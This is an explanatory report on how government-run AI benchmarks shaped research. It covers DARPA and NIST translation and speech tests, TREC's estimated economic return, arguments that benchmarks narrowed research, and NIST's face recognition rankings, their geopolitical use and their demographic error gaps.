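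A team at IBM, working partly with DARPA's money, supplied the automatic score in 2001. It is called BLEU, and it measures how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with translations by people. Suppose that the human version is "the committee will meet on Tuesday morning" and the machine's version is "the committee will meet on Thursday morning". Six of the machine's seven single words match. So do four of its six pairs of neighboring words, three of its five runs of three, and two of its four runs of four. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root:

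BLEU = (6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4) = 0.64

The full formula also lowers the score of a translation that is too short, but these two are the same length. "The panel will gather on Tuesday morning" is a correct translation, but it shares no run of four words with the human version, so one of the fractions is zero and so is the score. The translation with the wrong day gets 0.64. NIST reduced this problem by using several human translations and calculating BLEU over a whole set of texts, where some long runs almost always match, but the score still depends more on word choice than on correct meaning.

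BLEU suited the statistical systems of the time, which learned from large collections of translated documents. In NIST's 2005 test, Google came first in both languages, scoring 0.51 for Arabic and 0.35 for Chinese. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California was second, with 0.47 and 0.31. Systran, a company whose founder had worked on the Georgetown project of the 1950s, entered a system based mainly on hand-written rules and scored 0.11 and 0.15.

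Human judges would have ranked the entries differently. In 2006, three translation researchers, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn, pointed out that the Arabic entry judges liked best in that test ranked only sixth by BLEU. The entry was unusual because English speakers had edited the machine's output, but BLEU did not capture the ways their editing had improved the translation.

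DARPA's next program, GALE, again concentrated on Arabic and Chinese, and added broadcasts and informal web text to the news. NIST's list dates the GALE translation tests from 2006. DARPA set accuracy targets for each phase and made continued funding depend on them, so it needed a score it could trust more than BLEU. In GALE, a human editor made as few changes as possible to the machine's output until it was fluent and had the same meaning as a reference translation. The score was the number of changes divided by the number of words in the reference. If the machine wrote "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" in a sentence with a seven-word reference, the editor would change one word, for an error rate of 14%. A fluent translation with the same meaning as the reference would need no changes and score 0%, even if its wording was different.

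This measure, the human-targeted translation edit rate, was closer to what an analyst needs, but it meant paying for human labor again. Teams still used automatic scores for daily work and saved the editors for official tests. BLEU remained in use after GALE and became the usual score in translation research. Google began offering its own statistical translation to the public in 2006, starting with Arabic and English. Neural networks replaced the statistical systems about ten years later, but researchers kept reporting BLEU.

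### What the sponsors chose

In all four cases the sponsor decided which languages, data and errors counted, based on its own needs. Travelers and newspaper readers had no say, even when the task was about flights or business news. The choice of Arabic and Chinese shows the government's interest in foreign material, which also extended to speech. In 1998 NIST tested the transcription of broadcast news in Spanish and Mandarin as well as English (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*).

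The air travel tests show how much could depend on the definition of an error. In November 1990 DARPA's committee decided, on "intuitive" grounds, that a wrong answer was twice as bad as no answer. In the next test, on 145 typed-out questions, systems from the research institute SRI and from Carnegie Mellon University tied:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Penalty of 2 for a wrong answer | Penalty of 1 for a wrong answer |
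|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 109 | 9 | 27 | 45/145 = 31% | 36/145 = 25% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 117 | 17 | 11 | 45/145 = 31% | 28/145 = 19% |

In 1993 DARPA's program manager dropped the extra penalty for wrong answers. Carnegie Mellon would have clearly won the earlier test under the new rule. Most developers appeared to change their strategies, and Pallett and colleagues noted that systems now seldom declined to answer.

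DARPA's control was limited because groups could often choose which tests to enter. Some developers consistently declined to report results for speech recorded with ordinary microphones, although DARPA's managers particularly wanted those results. In 1992 DARPA therefore had NIST run a trial in which the contractors had to freeze their systems before they knew what kind of speech they would be tested on. The next year the organizers offered an optional test on articles from the *San Jose Mercury* to find out whether systems trained on the *Wall Street Journal* could cope with a different newspaper, but nobody entered.

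## How much progress did the tests cause, and what did they crowd out?

Shared tests probably sped up research on speech recognition and text search, but nobody knows by how much. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with a similar field that had the same computers, data and money but no shared tests, and no such field exists. The lack of a comparison also weakens the claim that the tests crowded out better ideas. Researchers on both sides have had to rely on surveys, interviews and counts of published papers. The most detailed attempt to quantify the benefits covers TREC, the text search program that NIST started in 1992.

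### The return on TREC

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate TREC's economic return. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) compared the years 1991 to 2009 with a hypothetical history in which no government agency supported anything like TREC. They conceded that another agency might eventually have set up a similar program, but nobody was publicly discussing one in the early 1990s. Private companies also had little reason to start one, because a company that paid people to judge thousands of documents would bear the whole cost, while its competitors could share the benefit.

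TREC cost NIST and its partners $29 million in 2009 dollars, and participants spent about $1 million more on fees and travel. The benefits were harder to value because many researchers couldn't say what they would have done without TREC, so the RTI team used a bidding game. Each respondent saw a sum of money and said whether TREC had contributed at least that much to their organization's research. The sum went up after a yes and down after a no.

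The opening sum came from a formula. The team took half the yearly cost of the researchers for whom the respondent could speak, added the price of joining an organization that distributes data, and multiplied the result by the number of years they had used TREC. It put the cost of one researcher at $146,326 a year and the membership at about $200,000 for a company. For ten researchers and ten years, the game would open at:

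(0.5 × 10 × $146,326 + $200,000) × 10 = $9.3 million

People's answers in such games can depend on the starting bid, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. They used the method anyway because the alternatives needed more respondents than they could be sure of getting.

The team received 404 responses and used the 93 from people at US organizations. Their valuations came to $105 million. The team then assumed that organizations that hadn't answered had gained as much from TREC per dollar of research spending, which raised the total to $153 million. After discounting later years at 7% a year, it calculated two returns for each dollar spent:

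Respondents only = $53.3 million / $15.9 million = 3.35

All organizations = $80.7 million / $15.9 million = 5.07

NIST has quoted the range of $3.35 to $5.07 in its presentations. But the team found its respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and of a professional group for search researchers, and 91 of the 93 had used TREC's test collections. Researchers who had no use for TREC were unlikely to answer, so the higher figure probably overstates the benefit to their organizations. On the other hand, both figures leave out the public's benefit from better search engines.

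Rowe and colleagues at RTI asked respondents separately about the public's gains. On average, the respondents estimated that people could find what they wanted on the web 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. The team took this to mean that searches took about half as long, but 215% faster means about a third as long. It advised readers to treat these results cautiously and left them out of its calculation of TREC's return. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research. But he told the team that TREC had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. That period covers most of the decade the respondents were assessing.

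Two other findings in the RTI report don't depend on guesses about money. In 1997 the researchers Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection. Most had improved significantly, so easier tests can't explain the rising scores. The report also traces Inktomi, an early web search engine, to a TREC paper by William Cooper. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was looking for search techniques around 1994 when colleagues led him to the paper, and he used Cooper's formula as the basis for Inktomi.

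### Computers, data and money

Better computers might have produced much of the same progress without any tests. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives evidence for both the tests and better computers as causes. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST managers who had introduced formal testing. They also spoke to John Makhoul, who helped build the hidden Markov models that BBN entered in DARPA's speech tests of 1987 and 1988. Makhoul recalled that linguists had dismissed such models, which dated from the 1960s, as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, the models had a poor reputation mainly because there was too little computing power and too few recordings to train them.

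In 1987 BBN's system narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon, and the next year it won decisively. By then computers were fast enough for the statistical method to work, so BBN might eventually have convinced its critics without a contest. The tests more plausibly explain why the critics gave way within two years, after qualitative debate had failed to settle the matter.

A similar question arises about the most famous result in AI benchmarking, the 2012 win by a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. AlexNet won by more than 10 percentage points. A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable values, or parameters, and LeNet had about 10,000.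 AlexNet's builders could train it because they had 1.3 million labeled pictures and graphics cards designed for video games.

Academic researchers created ImageNet, so its success is evidence for shared tests in general and only indirectly for government programs. Governments did supply some earlier test data. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers used for years to try out new methods, is an improved version of a NIST dataset.

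It is hard to separate how much progress came from the tests and how much came from the data, because the test programs often paid for the data. Before TREC, the largest collection that search researchers commonly used had about 12,000 documents, and TREC's first collection was about 60 times as large. The contest also helped to make the data, because NIST found the relevant documents by pooling the competitors' results. In principle, though, an agency could have released the documents and relevance judgments without holding a contest.

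Industry demand explains more of the progress after 2012 than before. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Kenneth Church, who had credited evaluation with winning back government funding, told them that "NIST no longer matters." In the late 1980s, AI start-ups were closing and investors had lost confidence in the field, although companies such as IBM continued their speech research.

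Shared tests might also have spread without DARPA. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* dates the first ones to the late 1950s. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, set up a public repository of datasets that became a standard source for comparing learning methods. But Aha couldn't make anyone's funding depend on these datasets. DARPA had the authority and money to make shared tests the norm, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out.

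### The case that tests narrowed research

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped turn AI into an "epistemic monoculture", a research community that pursues one approach, building ever larger neural networks, and judges its work by one value, accuracy. They compare it to planting a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces diversity.

Their explanation is that if journals and conferences want the best score yet on a known test, the safest project for a researcher's career is a small improvement to the current best system. A new kind of system might take years to catch up. Researchers also stop reporting qualities that the test doesn't measure. Early papers on machine learning often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which systems learn from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced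 these curves.

Koch and Peterson measured the narrowing by searching 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms related to five approaches. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats their conclusion that the older methods faded away, but the counts support only the weaker claim that these methods lost share in a fast-growing field.

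The timing also complicates the argument, because accuracy on shared tests was already the main standard in the 1990s and 2000s, when several families of methods competed and rose and fell in popularity. Koch and Peterson explain that reviewers and theorists still valued other qualities, such as simplicity, and that no method was far ahead on accuracy. After 2012, companies found they could reliably raise scores by adding data and computing power. A senior scientist at Apple told the two sociologists that a breakthrough was unpredictable, but with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" an improvement. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are so hard to interpret that other ways of judging them became less practical, which made researchers depend even more on benchmarks.

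DARPA's tests therefore set the standard by which neural networks later won, but 25 years of testing without the companies' money had not produced a monoculture. Koch and Peterson list high energy use and poor explainability among the drawbacks of this monoculture. They also concede that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, researchers gave up control of their agenda.

Researchers have also concentrated on fewer datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied about 27,000 papers on 133 tasks, using a website that records which datasets each paper uses. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If 25 papers each use one of five datasets, with 17 using the most popular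 and two using each of the others, the coefficient is 0.60.

That was the median for a task in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in language research. The dominant datasets came from a few elite institutions. In most tasks, more than half of papers used data created for a different task.

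The common task method concentrates research to some extent by design, because systems that run on different data can't be compared. A DARPA speech test in which every team used the same recordings would have a coefficient of 1. The borrowing is more worrying, because a high score on data made for another purpose may show little about the task at hand. The study also covers years in which companies and universities, rather than governments, produced most of the important benchmarks, so it can't show that the DARPA programs caused the concentration.

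### Methods that get worse before they get better

Speech researchers had complained about narrowing much earlier. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that the usual practice of pursuing only methods that lower the word error rate often suppresses innovation. Because laboratories had spent years tuning the leading systems, almost any sufficiently new method would raise the error rate at first, even if it could eventually do better. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a longer article under the same title.

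Suppose an established system has an error rate of 10% after a decade of tuning. A new method starts at 15% and would reach 7% after three years of similar work. A sponsor who compares the two after one year will probably drop the new method. Bourlard described cases where researchers improved speech recognition by first accepting more errors. In one case, the error rate rose to 130%.

Such cases show that the problem was real, but they don't help a sponsor decide what to do. Most ideas that raise the error rate are bad, and a sponsor may not be able to tell them from the good ones in the first year.

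The critics could pursue their ideas within DARPA's program. At one of its workshops, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues presented a system for transcribing broadcast news, described in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*. The system combined a neural network with hidden Markov models, an approach that speech engineers widely adopted after 2010. The delay fits Bourlard's complaint, but also the rival explanation that neural networks needed faster computers and more data.

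Defenders of benchmarks credit a shared test with overcoming experts' skepticism about neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that simple networks couldn't solve a certain class of problems, and interest collapsed for nearly two decades. Neural networks came back in the late 1980s but lost ground again by the early 2000s, largely because they were difficult to train. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was still "a lot of stigma" around the approach. He thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new era because AlexNet's victory came in late 2012.

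Wilson and Bourlard describe different stages in a method's development. A shared test helps an unpopular method once that method can beat the leading one, as it helped hidden Markov models in 1988 and neural networks in 2012. Before that point, the same test gives sponsors a reason to stop funding it. LeNet and AlexNet were 23 years apart, and a small group of committed researchers kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion.

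### Rewarding one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom developed a model that helps explain why scored work can displace unscored work. Their 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begins with proposals to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that this would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the exam.

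In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between two equally tiring tasks. The employer can measure only one, but the other is essential. Since most people don't mind some work, the worker will do a certain amount for a fixed wage and divide it however the employer likes.

Suppose the worker is a speech laboratory and the employer is a government sponsor. For a fixed grant, the laboratory will put in 10 units of effort, which it can divide between improving accuracy on the official test and making the system work with cheap microphones. Each unit spent on the test adds one point to the score, while work on microphones adds none. Suppose also that the system's value to the sponsor is the square root of the product of the two efforts, so the system is worthless if the laboratory neglects either task entirely.

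| Effort on the test (= score) | Effort on cheap microphones | Value to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | √25 = 5 |
| 8 | 2 | √16 = 4 |
| 9 | 1 | √9 = 3 |
| 10 | 0 | √0 = 0 |

If the sponsor pays a fixed grant, it can ask for an even split and get a system worth 5. If it pays a bonus for each point on the test, the laboratory earns more for every unit it moves from microphones to the test, so it moves them all, which doubles the score but reduces the system's value to zero. A larger bonus might persuade the laboratory to put in 12 units, but all 12 would go to the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under these conditions the best contract has no bonus, however accurately the employer can measure the first task.

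Real laboratories don't go to this extreme, because researchers also care about their reputations and about whether their systems work. In the model, the reward for the score should be stronger if work on the test also makes the system better with cheap microphones, and weaker if the two tasks compete. In DARPA's speech program, the tasks seem to have competed at least some of the time, since developers tended to avoid the tests on ordinary microphones and on a second newspaper.

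The model also assumes that a laboratory on a fixed grant will do what its sponsor wants, and DARPA's history makes that doubtful. From the 1960s the agency gave a few leading AI groups large grants with few conditions. Drawing on an official history of Strategic Computing, DARPA's big program of the 1980s, Koch and Peterson report that many managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and that researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. So the managers judged the results by watching the speaker and the audience for signs of confidence or nervousness.

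Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can keep some of the benefits of measurement by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. A research agency could likewise fund some laboratories according to their scores and give others several years to work on methods that still make more errors than existing ones.

### How much a ranking can prove

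A sponsor that pays by score needs to know whether the winner has the better method. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should value ideas above small gains on leaderboards, collects evidence that the winner often does not. The choice of test set can affect a ranking more than the methods do, and random differences between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports.

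These findings cast more doubt on narrow wins than on large ones. Chance can't plausibly explain AlexNet's lead of more than 10 points or the steep fall in error rates on DARPA's naval task. But a sponsor that cuts off a team for finishing one point behind may be discarding the better method, which would narrow research without rewarding accuracy.

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that scientists now use benchmark scores to support claims the tests' designers never meant them to support. A falling error rate shows that systems got better at a task, but it can't by itself show that the contest caused the improvement or that researchers would have learned less by another route.

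Researchers can't fully explain why the rankings are reliable. Statisticians traditionally advised researchers to lock test data away, but machine learning researchers published theirs and reused them for years. According to the usual theory, this reuse should have made the rankings worthless. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* sums up the puzzle: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems still lists why they worked among its research questions.

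## What happened when a US agency ranked the world's face recognition companies?

NIST ranks face recognition software from any organization in the world that chooses to enter. American agencies consult the results before they buy. Chinese companies, including some that the US government later put on a trade blacklist, have used the results to promote surveillance products.

The ranking descends from FERET, short for Face Recognition Technology, a project the US Defense Department began funding in 1993. Researchers built a shared collection of 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people, some of whom they photographed again months or years later. Laboratories ran their programs on the same pictures in three rounds of tests between 1994 and 1997.

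Companies were already selling face recognition by 2000, when the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) began. Five companies took part in the first test, according to *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?* In 2023 NIST divided the program in two, as Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported. One part, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), now covers identifying people, and the other covers tasks such as estimating a person's age.

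Entry is free. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developer never sees. Even NIST doesn't see how the program works, so a company can top the list without revealing its methods to rivals. In the one-to-one test, which NIST has run continuously since February 2017, developers can send a new version every four months.

### Two kinds of error

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. It can make two kinds of error: matching photographs of different people, called a false match, or failing to match two photographs of the same person, called a false non-match.

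Suppose a tester has ten pairs of photographs, five of each kind:

| Pairs | Similarity scores | Errors at a threshold of 50 | Errors at a threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 92, 88, 81, 74, 58 | 0 of 5 (false non-match rate 0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Different people | 65, 41, 33, 27, 12 | 1 of 5 (false match rate 20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so neither error rate means much alone. NIST therefore sets each program's threshold to give the same false match rate, such as 1 in 100,000, and ranks programs by their false non-match rates.

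The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that the group had used the default threshold of 80%, when the manual recommended 99% for police work. The dispute appears in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

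Searching a database is harder than comparing two pictures. If a search consists of separate comparisons, each with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a person who isn't in a database of a million people will still match about ten of them:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

### How far the errors fell

NIST (2018) announced that software had become 20 times better at searching a database in four years. The share of searches that failed was 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) give the details in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, for which they repeated a 2013 test exactly, with the same 1.6 million people in the database.

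| How a search could fail | Best result, October 2013 | Best result, June 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right person was not in the top 20 | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) | 19 times |
| The right person was not ranked first | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) | 18 times |
| The right person's score was too low, with the threshold set so that 1 in 1,000 searches for people not in the database gave a false match | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) | 6 times |

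The headline figure applies to searches in which a person reviews a list of candidates. The gain was about a third as large in searches where software alone determines whether to raise an alarm.

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* gives NIST part of the credit for advances in the field, but NIST's results make it doubtful that testing was the main cause. NIST was already testing between 2010 and 2013, yet in that time NEC, the Japanese company that led the field, reduced its misses by only about 30%, and other active developers by around 10%. The large gains came after companies switched to neural networks, which researchers had first tested on other collections, such as a university set of news photographs. NIST's test probably helped the new method spread, because any company still selling older software could see how far behind it was. By 2018 at least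 28 developers had beaten the best result of 2013.

FAS reports that the lowest error rates continued to fall between 2020 and 2025, to a third of their 2020 level in NIST's one-to-one test and a fifth in mugshot searches. In early 2025 the best program missed 0.05% of people in a database of 1.6 million, though NIST allowed it three times as many false matches as in the last row of the table. On March 30, 2026, the leading one-to-one program missed 1 in 500 matching pairs of mugshots at a false match rate of one in a million.

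Those are good photographs of people facing the camera. The program that was best with mugshots missed about 1 person in 30 when it matched pictures from a kiosk to visa photographs.

### A ranking becomes national news

In June 2017 the Shanghai start-up Yitu came first in four categories of the one-to-one test. In one category it recognized 95.5% of matching pairs, while the Russian company Vocord recognized 93.5% (Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test*). Later that year Yitu won the prize for search accuracy in a contest sponsored by the intelligence research agency IARPA (Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge*). By June 2018 three Chinese and two Russian organizations held the first five places in the one-to-one test (Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial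 Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*).

Chinese entries took all five places that November. *China Daily* (2018) and CGTN (2018), both state outlets, ran the headline "Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition". The companies Yitu and SenseTime each had two of the winning programs, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had the fifth. According to the story, Yitu had won a third "top prize" in a row, although NIST's vendor test has no prizes. The institute posted the *China Daily* version on its website.

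The reports didn't explain that NIST runs several tests. The placings they gave match the one-to-one test, which Yitu had led since 2017. On November 30, about a week after the first reports, NIST published its results for searches. Microsoft led the main list, but the winner depended on the measure. In a database of 12 million people, Microsoft most often put the right person first. When NIST set the threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 searches for people not in the database gave a false match, the Chinese Academy's institute missed 10.7% of people, Yitu 12.4% and Microsoft 15.8%. Newspapers in either country could have reported a national victory using results published within two weeks of each other.

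American vendors soon advertised a comeback. As Identity Week reported, Ever AI, a US company, told the trade publication Planet Biometrics that American technology had "caught up with China and Russia". The company added that US government agencies and companies were reluctant to use foreign software for important work. ROC, another US vendor, later compared itself with smaller groups of its own choosing, which a company can lead without ranking first in the world. It promoted its scores as the "best in the West", according to Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy on latest NIST FRTE*, and ROC (2025) called its product "the leading American-made solution".

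In June 2018 the State Department chose software from Idemia, a company based in France, to screen passport applications. The department cited the software's accuracy in NIST's tests compared with that of other suppliers from outside Russia and China.

### Selling surveillance with an American score

In February 2019 Tom Simonite asked in *Wired* why Chinese companies were advertising their results in a test run by NIST, a US government agency. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* summarizes what he found. A Yitu scientist said customers in China and abroad asked about the test. Ever AI's chief executive described "a pretty steady stream of customers" since its results came out, and an executive at NEC's American branch said federal agencies always checked with NIST before they bought. Of more than 60 entrants whose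 home country *Wired* could determine, 19 were Russian or Chinese.

Dozens of countries had by then bought Chinese face recognition products, for uses ranging from police body cameras to citywide camera networks. The South China Morning Post article *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech* named Singapore, Pakistan, Zimbabwe and Ecuador among the buyers, but didn't trace any sale to a NIST score. The vendors also had low prices and a large home market, so we can't tell how many sales they owed to the ranking.

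The newspaper had obtained a draft bill by Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, that would have barred companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the test. His office had sent it to NIST for comment in May 2019. In an internal email, a NIST official predicted that "foreign bad actors" with access to the test would be a "recurring concern".

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii and the camera maker Hikvision on its Entity List over their alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American companies need a license to export listed technology to firms on that list. The four companies could still enter tests run by NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. In January 2024 the Defense Department added Megvii to its own list of companies that it accuses of supporting the Chinese military. In March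 2024 Megvii tied for first place on visa photographs in NIST's test, with a false non-match rate of 0.03%, according to ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report* (2024).

Members of Congress have since objected to a similar arrangement at the FBI, which keeps a list of certified biometric products. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP said in *Select Committee Asks FBI to Stop Certifying CCP Surveillance Tech* that a listing was a "seal of approval" that Chinese companies could use in marketing worldwide. NIST says in its reports that it does not endorse any product, but customers abroad may treat a first-place ranking as an endorsement.

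### Who gets misidentified

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of how errors differ between groups of people. It tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had labels for race. For the rest, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and chose 24 countries that have had relatively little long-distance immigration.

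Most face recognition systems use one threshold for everyone. An airport might choose a threshold that lets through 1 in 100,000 impostors from one group. If another group's false match rate is 100 times higher, the same threshold lets through 1 in 1,000 of that group's impostors. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies hid such differences by comparing groups at equal false match rates rather than at one threshold.

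NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the immigration application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

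Several programs developed in China reversed part of this pattern and had low false match rates for East Asian faces. They were probably trained on more photographs of East Asian faces, but the study did not examine causes. The finding was possible only because Chinese companies could submit programs for testing.

Two Washington organizations drew opposite conclusions. EPIC's *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) emphasized the hundredfold difference and repeated the privacy group's call for a worldwide moratorium on face surveillance. EPIC described the difference as one between white faces and Asian and African American faces, but the factor of 100 in NIST's summary compares people born in different countries. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) argued that the best programs had "vanishingly small" differences and that critics had judged the technology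 by its worst examples.

NIST's search results partly supported ITIF, a technology policy think tank. For a few search programs, including one from Idemia, NIST could detect no difference in false matches between demographic groups. But in the one-to-one test, even highly accurate programs could have unequal false match rates. According to FAS, the most accurate program in March 2025 falsely matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65 and about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. That ratio of 358 to 1 compares two extreme groups, and such ratios are unreliable because the samples are small. Across the ten best programs, the false match rate for all West Africans was still, on average, about 23 times the rate for all Eastern Europeans.

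### Did vendors narrow the gaps?

NIST had been giving developers their one-to-one results by demographic group since 2017. But in its 2019 report, NIST conceded that developers had a stronger incentive to lower their overall false non-match rate, which was their main reason for entering. It therefore planned to publish a score that would encourage them to equalize false matches across groups.

One candidate, described in a 2022 draft, divides the false match rate of the worst-off group by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. Suppose three groups have 1, 10 and 100 false matches per million comparisons:

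Geometric mean = (1 × 10 × 100)^(1/3) = 10

Score = 100 / 10 = 10

A score of 1 would mean equal rates. Using an ordinary average, which would be 37, would give a score of only 2.7, because the worst-off group's high rate also raises the average. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists this score for each program, along with several other measures. NIST sets every program's threshold to the same overall false match rate, so a vendor can't improve its fairness score by choosing a stricter threshold.

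In 2022 the scores ranged from slightly above 6 to more than 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The vendor Corsight announced that its program had equal false match rates for Black and white people. The program's score was 20.63, so at least one other group had a false match rate about 20 times the typical one.

FAS looked for change over time among the 20 most accurate one-to-one programs, which came from 12 companies. Eight of them had submitted at least four versions. Some had greatly reduced the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years of their first evaluation. Others hadn't, and in some cases the ratio had grown even though the number of errors fell. If error rates of 2% and 4% drop to 1% and 2%, the gap halves, but the second group still has twice the error rate.

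The mixed result shows that vendors can narrow the gaps, but not that NIST's figures made them do so. The best evidence for an effect is testimony from Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, who told FAS that NIST's evaluations had helped the company find and reduce differences between racial groups. He has an interest in saying so, and he also maintained that the differences his company sees in practice are only about 1.5 to 1. Companies also faced other pressure. In 2018 the academic study "Gender Shades" found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex did badly on dark-skinned women, and Microsoft quickly improved its program without any government test.

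NIST's table let vendors start advertising fairness as well as accuracy. When IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its latest results in August, the version of the release on the security industry site asmag listed a "top tier" rating for fairness alongside first places for accuracy.

### Whose photographs, and which uses

In March 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont raised a different criticism in *Slate*, that NIST was testing commercial software on pictures of people who had never agreed to it, including visa applicants and people under arrest. In its demographic report that December, NIST said that agencies had collected all four of its sets of photographs for authorized travel, immigration or law enforcement purposes. That explains why the government had the pictures, but it doesn't answer the objection that the people in them hadn't consented to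 a second use.

NIST could perhaps have used volunteers for some of this work. FERET's 1,199 people can form about 718,000 pairs, too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million. But 20,000 volunteers would form about 200 million pairs, in which a program with that rate would make about 200 false matches. Comparing many small groups would take more people. Volunteers couldn't have replaced the 12 million people in the largest search test, which was meant to show how programs perform on a database of that size.

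The photographs also limit how useful the scores are to the police. The demographic study used no surveillance video, while wrongful arrests often begin with a blurred picture from a security camera. FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In many police searches, the software has no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the suspect isn't in the database. The false match rates in NIST's table don't apply to such a search. The outcome depends on how an officer judges the candidates, which NIST doesn't test.

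### The price of open entry

Entry was voluntary, and as of early 2019 neither Amazon nor IBM had taken part, although both sold face recognition to American police. A police department could therefore look up Yitu's error rate but not Amazon's. Amazon said it hadn't entered because it couldn't separate the software from its cloud service.

Schatz's bill would have excluded Chinese and Russian companies from NIST's tests. It would also have kept American buyers from seeing how far their own suppliers trailed in the one-to-one test, and Ever AI from showing that it was catching up. The excluded companies would have lost a credential but kept their software and their customers at home. NIST never shared competitors' methods with them, so the main benefit it could withdraw was publicity.

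NIST could reduce that benefit while keeping the test open by extending the advertising ban in its GenAI program to face recognition. The ban would be hard to enforce against a company in Shanghai or a state newspaper. It would also stop vendors from promoting their fairness results, which would remove one commercial reason to improve them.

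## Did other countries copy American contests and chase the rankings?

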